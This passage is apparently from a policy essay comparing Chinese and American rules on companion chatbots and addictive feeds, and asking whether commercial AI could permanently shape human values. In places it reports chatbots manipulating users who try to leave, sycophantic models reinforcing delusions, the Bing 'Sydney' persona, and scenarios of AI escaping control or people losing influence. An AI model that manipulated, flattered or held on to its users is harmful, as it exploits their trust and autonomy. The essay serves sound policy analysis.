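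The official data will do little to show whether people become less dependent on companion chatbots. Chinese companies must report users' ages and how long they use the services, but these reports go to provincial regulators, and the measures do not require anyone to publish them. California will publish company reports from July 2027, but SB 243 limits them to suicide procedures and the number of referrals to crisis services.

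### Feeds for children

China has had national rules for recommender systems since March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), every service must let users switch off personalized recommendations and tell them roughly how the recommendations work. Services also need a mode for minors that restricts content and usage time. Companies whose algorithms could shape public opinion must register them with the government. Like the measures on companion chatbots, the 2022 rules combine political and consumer protection. They prohibit algorithms that induce addiction and direct companies to promote "mainstream" values.

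The switch may protect adults less than hoped, because many will probably never use it, and turning off X's ranking did not undo its political effects. Time limits for children apply automatically, at least if the company knows which users are children.

ByteDance has set stricter limits for children in China than in the United States. Since 2021 its Chinese video app, Douyin, has limited registered users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. TikTok, the version for other countries, introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18 in 2023, but teenagers can enter a passcode to keep watching. Children in China can get around their limit too, for instance by borrowing a parent's phone.

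TikTok could legally have adopted Douyin's limits in the United States, but if it had done so alone, its youngest users would have switched to Instagram and YouTube once they reached the limit. The Chinese government requires every large platform to have a mode for minors, so Douyin loses less to its rivals by enforcing one. This supports the first of the five claims, that competition rewards products that raise engagement, and shows that an industry-wide rule can weaken that incentive.

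California also restricted addictive feeds for minors in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* (2024). A stricter law, AB 1709, signed in September 2026, bars platforms from offering features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to anyone under 16. Parents can no longer consent on a child's behalf, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Under another law signed that day, large platforms whose carelessness injures a child can owe up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages if that is more.

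The history of AB 1709 shows how differently the two systems make rules. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026) would have stopped children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. Civil society groups objected, and EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, says it worked with lawmakers to restrict platform design instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its definition of an addictive feature is so broad that the law amounts to a ban on social media for children.

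That objection has some force, because a platform can comply by removing the features or by barring children from the service. The law also requires platforms to verify ages before offering the features, so adults who want them may have to prove their age. Chinese officials also invited comments on the draft companion measures, but groups that disagreed with the final version could not challenge it in court.

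### The American lawsuits

Lawsuits have been the greatest financial risk for American companies, and they can begin before a legislature has acted. Two cases about teenagers became so well known that *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses them to introduce its account of how America governs AI companions.

Megan Garcia brought the first of these cases against Character.AI in 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as speech protected by the Constitution. That November, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families,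 so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death. California's new law is named after the second case, which Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about whether the company had misled the public about children's safety. These verdicts are findings, unlike the claims in a complaint, but the Los Angeles case concerned one person and did not establish how often social media harms others in the same way.

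In late August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by American states that features of its products harm children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that it also agreed to change features such as endless scrolling and autoplay for minors. The payment is about a month of Meta's revenue and roughly 600,000 times the largest fine in China's companion measures. That fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for a violation that harms someone's life or health. Chinese companies fear the regulator mainly because it can close a service.

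On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people that many competitors lack. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

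These are allegations, and the claim about engineering may be the hardest to prove. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic April 2025 update suggests carelessness more than a plan. Internal documents could show otherwise, and a lawsuit gives the states a way to obtain them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, presents the suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Democratic California is passing its own laws, so neither party seems willing to leave the matter to the market.

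The American lawsuits have advantages over the Chinese approach. Parents can sue without a regulator's permission, companies have to answer in public, and the government's political preferences do not decide who may complain. But lawsuits are slow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and the company settled almost three years later. China's rules for companion chatbots went from draft to in force in under seven months.

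A more serious limitation for the second claim is that courts usually require an injury. Nguyen and colleagues found many more signs of overreliance than of visible harm in companion users' conversations. Someone who spends most evenings with a chatbot, and would regret it on reflection, may have no damages to show a jury. The lawsuits therefore address the worst outcomes but not most consumer capture.

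### A Chinese companion for American users

Both American and Chinese companies have made manipulative companion apps. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, gave manipulative replies to goodbyes more often than the American app Replika did. MiniMax offers a separate companion app, Xingye, in China. The company removed an earlier one, Glow, from several Chinese app stores in 2023 because of pornographic content.

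China's measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft did not cover products aimed at users overseas, and the final version keeps the same territorial wording. As a result, a user in Shanghai who tells Xingye that she wants to leave has a legal right to a prompt exit, but a Talkie user in Chicago does not, even though the same company makes both apps.

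Consumer capture is American mainly in that America has been a profitable and lightly regulated place to practice it. Chinese companies compete there under the same incentives as other companies, and their government has not tried to stop them. This weakens the argument that a China-led transition would spare the world from commercial influence. If Chinese companies came to dominate the market for companion chatbots in Brazil or Nigeria, people there would not get China's protections unless Beijing extended them or their own governments passed similar laws. The chatbots they used could still run on models that Chinese companies had trained to avoid certain political subjects.

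The same applies to American exports. Adam's Law protects children in California, and Meta's settlement is with American states. A child in Lagos will benefit only if the companies decide that one product for everyone is cheaper to maintain than two.

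## Whether commercial influence on values would become permanent

California's new laws and Meta's settlement show that American voters, legislators and courts can still change commercial products. The last of the five claims is that such correction would eventually fail. For that to happen, a harmful influence would have to do much more than last for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and popular attitudes. Many countries turned against smoking anyway.

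Commercial AI might influence people's values permanently, which tobacco did not, in at least three ways. Companies could keep training models on preferences that earlier models had shaped, until people's values stopped changing. Governments and markets could stop depending on people, whose objections would then have no effect. Or people could make a few irreversible decisions while a temporary influence was strongest.

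### Models that learn from people they have influenced

A company trains a chatbot partly on what people write and which answers they like. The chatbot affects what those people think, and the company then trains the next version on their new writing and ratings. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to find out when it would make a false belief permanent in a whole population.

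In the model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and consults the same AI system, which combines everyone's estimates into its own. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice and report the inflated result to the AI.

Suppose that 100 people use the AI, that it gives each person's opinion 20 percent of full weight, and that each person gives the AI's opinion 10 percent. Multiplying 100 by 0.2 and 0.1 gives 2, so the weight of old opinions doubles each time they pass from people to the AI and back. New measurements add only a fixed amount, and early errors soon outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth if this product is above 1 and always does if it is 1 or less.

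People tend to give each voice less weight as a crowd grows, so a chatbot with a billion users would not necessarily exceed that limit. In the model, people also never talk to each other, and the AI learns only from them. Real people argue with friends and check facts, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how much this would weaken the loop.

They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether a shrinking population is good for the young, opinions converged near one extreme. A small OpenAI model played both the people and the authority, so some of the convergence may come from that model's tendencies.

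The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in messages that 167,062 people sent to versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, six measures all suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues do not know what caused the drops. People may have been using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without their views narrowing.

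For this loop to lock in values, models would have to push most people in a similar direction, and people's other sources of moral guidance would have to be too weak to counter that influence. Experience is one such source. Some Claude users regretted sending a message it had written, and regret like this resembles the independent measurements that keep the mathematical model from drifting. But experience can also reinforce the influence. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who act on distorted values may end up in circumstances that reflect them, much as someone can lose themselves in a relationship for decades. Similarly, X users who had switched off the ranking algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to.

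The loop does not depend on the profit motive. A charity's chatbot or a state-approved Chinese one could also produce it. Competition strengthens the loop by rewarding companies that train models on users' approval, but it also gives people several models to consult.

Those models are not fully independent of each other. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies can adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Companies noticed Sydney and now usually train their products not to behave that way, but they might be slower to act on a change that users liked.

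### Institutions that no longer need people

People influence governments and markets by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have even more influence because these institutions cannot function without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate people and limits how badly it can treat them. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Payments to labor have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

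Culture depends on people, so a custom that ruins the community practicing it tends to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, selected and distributed most stories and opinions, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to pass it on.

People could lose this influence without any AI seizing power. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI may be acting sensibly, and so may a government that automates its police, but each such decision leaves people with less leverage. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich and well entertained, but their wishes have little effect on the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities.

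Commercial influence could make people less inclined to resist it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of the process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern markets and states. The paper also states that social media algorithms have already shifted election results. The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram do not support such a strong claim.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the human members mostly pass on what the AI proposes, the work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs it. They count only some lost skills as a loss of power. Someone who relies on GPS may be unable to navigate by the stars but still decides where to go, while someone who can no longer work out what to say to their partner has lost some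 power as well.

Commercial influence on values would become permanent only if AI did most of the work, institutions became indifferent to people as a result, and elections were too weak to restrain those institutions. The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. They can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they often have less need to listen to citizens they do not tax.

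In *Liberalism Forever*, a defense of markets and democracy published in August 2026, Goldstein and Salib doubt that oil states are a good comparison. The theory behind the comparison concerns income from abroad that the state owns and a few people can collect, whereas a government that taxed AI companies at home would still depend on their owners' cooperation. Norway has enormous oil wealth, yet its government remains responsive to its citizens. Voters who lost their jobs would also demand redistribution, and the money would keep them important as customers. Some people might earn more than before, because AI could be too valuable elsewhere to use for work that people can do.

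Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They write that when citizens live on payments from the state, it gains leverage over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. Norway is only partly reassuring, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are strong beforehand, which is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But Norway offers little evidence about automated police and soldiers, which would not refuse an order to stop an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with leaders, but an obedient AI would not.

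Their reply therefore relies heavily on votes. It works best if voters still want something different from what the most powerful companies and officials want to give them.

### Irreversible decisions made too early

An influence that lasted only ten years could still have permanent effects if people made an irreversible decision in that time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses several possible examples, including decisions about who may claim resources in space, what rights AI systems should have, and who should govern a project to build AI far more capable than people. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed much of it first could outgrow every rival without a war.

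This possibility requires the least from commercial AI, because companies would not have to keep influencing people after the decision. But it also requires that the decision come soon, that later generations be unable to undo it, and that people would have chosen differently after reflection. The United States is already permissive about private companies extracting resources in space, and few people have debated how that policy would work on a vast scale. Congress could still change the policy, but doing so would be much harder after a company had built power stations around the sun.

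Since few people would make such decisions, flattered leaders may be a greater danger than a distracted public. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have good moral character with one surrounded by yes-men. In research on sycophancy, people who received one-sided advice about their quarrels sometimes called it objective, and a minister who asked a chatbot about a treaty might make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write their speeches, but nobody seems to have measured whether using AI changes what politicians decide.

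One safeguard is to give important laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started to renegotiate them after five years and had a definitive settlement four years later. An expiry date would protect people from their own hasty decisions, provided someone could still enforce it when the date came.

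### Why better advice might not be enough

AI could also give people much better moral advice than they have ever had. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that each person might use AI to simulate billions of ways of reflecting, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Many moral disagreements might turn out to be factual. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, may only be predicting different consequences.

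The essay nevertheless argues that people's values probably would not converge. People start from different values and would choose different ways to reflect on them, so they could reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. Small differences could grow as reflection continues, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

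MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar conclusions whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth would probably seem strange to most people, who might ignore it or avoid learning it. Many people already give less to charity than they believe they should. If there are none, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same place.

People may also not want to act on what they would conclude after long reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after many years of reflection, you would rather spend the money on strangers. You would probably still buy the present. Forethought expects many people to see their more reflective selves as alien and not want their advice. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and they ask them how to carry it out but rarely ask whether it is wrong.

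Greater wealth might not change this. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, but they give away about $50 billion.

It then lists what could prevent a very good future even if people's values converged. Humanity might go extinct. It might never choose its future, so that the outcome depended on which groups and habits outcompeted others. False beliefs might spread so effectively that people could not escape them, or early decisions might leave later generations without good options. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between groups with different values, but trade could fail if a few people held all the power or if a majority banned what a minority cared about most.

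Two of these obstacles closely resemble the danger from markets. If competition between products determined what people wanted, nobody would have chosen the result. Engagement optimization can also favor ideas that spread well over ideas that are true.

But the essay also weakens the complaint against companies. If most people would never act on open-ended reflection anyway, a chatbot that distracts them from it takes away less than it seems to. Someone who picks an AI adviser that agrees with them might otherwise have picked a newspaper that did. The loss is greater for the few who would have reflected and changed their minds. Forethought thinks that even a very small minority with good values could achieve a great deal by trading with others, so distracting those few could matter out of proportion to their number.

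### Whether markets would correct the error

Goldstein and Salib think that people who worry about lock-in are repeating a mistake Karl Marx made. He saw real problems in early industrial societies, such as low wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. He did not foresee how markets and democratic governments would respond. Wages rose, and governments built welfare states.

One argument is that markets bring out knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Someone looking for an apartment may not know how much they value a balcony until they see what one costs. Another is that democracies can correct errors even when voters don't know the best policy, because voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote out the people in charge. This becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain.

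The argument is weaker when a product changes what people want. Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where no change would benefit one person without harming another. Here, "benefit" means getting more of what one prefers. Goldstein and Salib say explicitly that welfare in this sense concerns the preferences people reveal by what they consume, not, for example, pleasure.

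Suppose Tom likes to spend three evenings a week with friends. He subscribes to a companion chatbot, and a year later he would rather talk to it every evening. The market satisfies his new preferences as well as it satisfied his old ones. The proof that markets satisfy people's preferences efficiently doesn't establish whether Tom's new preferences are better than his old ones.

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Factory smoke is an example, and a tax on it can make the factory's owner take the harm into account. Tom's friends are harmed in this way when they lose time with him, as are other citizens if he stops following politics. A government could in principle tax the company for these harms, although measuring them would be difficult. But Tom agreed to the transaction, so any harm to him is not an externality in the usual sense.

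Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining so easy that people could settle many externalities among themselves. That would not help Tom, because while he still values his friends, he cannot negotiate with the person he will become. But if he worried about changing in this way, he could commit himself in advance by paying for an app that limited his time with the chatbot. A company could earn money by selling that app.

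Markets are also better able to deal with deception. Goldstein and Salib predict that AI will make it cheaper to check quality and detect fraud. For example, a shopper's own AI might detect that a chatbot favored sponsored books. Their reply therefore addresses hidden advertising and harm to outsiders fairly well, but it does not address a change in what customers want when they like the change.

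They come close to conceding this. They say that value lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consists of objective goods such as friendship and art. They add that moral progress is not essential to their case, because markets can promote welfare even among selfish people. That argument addresses fears of poverty or dictatorship, but not the complaint that people have come to want the wrong things.

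Voters could fill the gap if enough of them saw a problem. But Tom would not appear in any count of victims, as people who died from smoking did, and he might vote against restricting his chatbot. The influence would not reach everyone equally, though, so Tom's sister, former users and people with strong religious or political convictions could still object. California restricted addictive feeds while millions of people were still using them happily, but it did so mostly to protect children. It is much harder to protect adults by law when they are content with their own use, and perhaps it should be.

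Goldstein and Salib also argue that people who shut out unwelcome moral ideas limit their chance to spread their own. A believer who retreats to the desert keeps his faith but may die without followers. If he goes out to preach, he might be persuaded by someone else. They add the condition that open exchange must favor truth over whatever spreads most easily. Ranked feeds may not meet this condition. Twitter's algorithm, for example, selected political posts that readers said they wanted less.

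### The price of a long reflection

If markets would interfere with people's values, one response would be to slow everything down until humanity had worked out what it valued. Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection would be either illiberal or nothing new. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and society changes radically as it grows. A government that wanted 200 years of reflection before such changes would have to block ordinary growth, perhaps by banning AI development and settlement in space.

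Otherwise, they say, the long reflection is what liberal societies have done for centuries, through public argument and repeated changes of mind. A third version would give the task to an AI that could do the thinking in an hour. If its conclusions differed greatly from what people believed, the government could force people to obey, which would be illiberal. Or it could let the AI argue its case like anyone else, and the AI might persuade very few people.

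This is a strong objection to halting all change, but a weaker one to postponing particular irreversible steps. A treaty that delayed claims on other star systems would not stop a bakery or a software company from growing. Countries would still have to verify and enforce the treaty, and the delay would cost more if it also covered resources near Earth.

If public argument in liberal societies is already humanity's long reflection, then defending liberalism includes protecting that argument from distortion, a consequence Goldstein and Salib do not explore. Much of it now takes place on ranked feeds, and more of it may soon involve chatbots.

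But a government with the power to protect people's reflection could abuse it. China's rules against manipulative companions also prohibit accounts of history that the Communist Party dislikes. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in democracies, where a state that decides which cultural influences are acceptable gains power over the citizens who are supposed to hold it to account. Rules against particular practices, such as obstructing someone who wants to leave a conversation, carry less of this risk than rules about which values are authentic.

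### A comfortable future under Chinese leadership

An Australian essayist who favors an American lead concedes that the average person might live fairly well in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. AI could help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960. If rebellion became impossible, the party might also relax some of its daily control over speech, though the essayist is not confident of this because secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed.

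The essayist prefers America mainly for its capacity for moral innovation. Over recent centuries, people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The essayist believes that most of these changes began in the West, and that a society open to strange ideas is more likely to produce the next one. The future might contain vast numbers of animals or digital minds whose treatment depends on such a change. Taiwan shares much of its culture with mainland China but has democratic institutions, which suggests that the mainland's political system is the obstacle to moral innovation there.

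A commenter replied that the West has also preserved some terrible ideas, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. But in an online survey, about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme punishment without end, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. This evidence is weak, because the researchers had excluded almost two thirds of respondents for unreliable answers.

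The same commenter also objected, more seriously, that Western institutions might not survive advanced AI either. An economy could come to run on copies of one central AI that all shared its values, because this would be more efficient than coordinating people who disagree. An American lead would then have little pluralism left to protect. The commenter slightly leaned towards a Chinese-led future, despite a family history with the party, but considered both futures very risky.

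Consumer capture weakens the case for moral innovation because free speech does not guarantee that anyone will listen to a new moral idea. The opponents of slavery began as a small minority, so moral change is still possible when the public is distracted. But distraction could slow that change, which would matter most if irreversible decisions came early.

Drexel (2026) goes further in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, arguing that American AI may erode American values more than it supports them. He mentions deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that amplify extreme content. These examples are plausible, but he doesn't measure their effects.

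Drexel is more persuasive about how values spread. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship. Inventing a technology first therefore does not guarantee that the inventor's values will spread with it. Drexel still wants America to lead, but he thinks the country needs a clear idea of what democratic AI should be for, and proposes a presidential council or a congressional commission to develop one.

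The June 2026 forum post that questioned the need to beat China concluded that China would not win the race, but that it "wouldn't be much worse if they did". Part of the reason was that China seemed more willing to slow down. Its government had refused some American chips to support domestic production and publicized court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI. The writer also doubted that America would share the wealth from AI fairly and expected it to help an oligarchy keep power.

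The post's writer could not find a Chinese model that had done as much psychological harm as GPT-4o, but Chinese companies also make manipulative AI companions. Much of the post is about a different danger, that an AI might escape human control. Someone could accept its reasoning about that danger without believing that the United States and China would treat their citizens equally well. One commenter would still rather trust the heads of American AI companies than the Chinese Communist Party. Another asked why anyone assumed that an American president would give up such a powerful tool.

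### How bad and how reversible

How bad an outcome is and whether people could escape it are separate questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two in its definition of permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A severe harm that ends after thirty years may do less total damage than a mild one that never ends.

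| Outcome | What people would lose | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI absorbs many Americans, but elections still work | Time, attention and some control over what they want | Regret, competing products, lawsuits and new laws |
| The same, after AI has replaced most workers and soldiers | Most of their influence over companies and the state | Elections, if officials still respect the results |
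| An American leader uses AI to end free elections | Political freedom | Resistance inside the government, or pressure from other countries |
| The Communist Party uses AI to secure its rule in China | Political freedom and knowledge of censored events | Reform or a split within the party |
| The Communist Party controls most of the world | The same, with few free countries left for comparison | Very little, if AI enforces its rule |

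Political control in China is clearly worse today than commercial influence in America. The Chinese state can imprison its critics, whereas an American who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it and complain to a newspaper. Commercial influence is also easier to reverse, because no single company can forbid people to criticize it or use something else.

Without advanced AI, China's political control may be less permanent than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan were once autocracies that invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both became democracies about two generations later. If AI did the skilled work, an autocracy would have less reason to educate people who might later demand rights. AI could therefore remove one of the main ways countries have escaped dictatorship. Americans would also have less leverage, but they would start with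 elections and independent courts.

How far a Chinese government could spread its values matters as much as how long it could keep them. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates three fears that people often combine. China might overthrow Western governments, its success might persuade other countries to copy it, or its government might become too strong for anyone to overthrow. Panickssery considers the first fear unfounded. A country that had only copied China could later change its mind, and a party that was secure only at home would lock in values only within China. Global lock-in by China would require far more power than an ordinary lead in AI would give it.

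Drexel doubts that either country will gain such a lead. Chinese companies have usually trailed American ones by only months, and America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Goldstein and Salib add that the technical argument for permanent lock-in assumes one institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. If they are right, neither government could easily impose its values on the world forever.

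Commercial influence could lock in values even while power remained divided, without a dominant institution to enforce them. Companies in several countries could keep renewing the same wants, and a rival that sold something less absorbing might lose customers. This kind of lock-in would be fragile because nobody would be enforcing it, and people who came to dislike the result could start to change it without first defeating a government. The danger would be much greater if a government also took control of the companies. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need people's labor. A ruler who took power then would gain control of products people already confided in.
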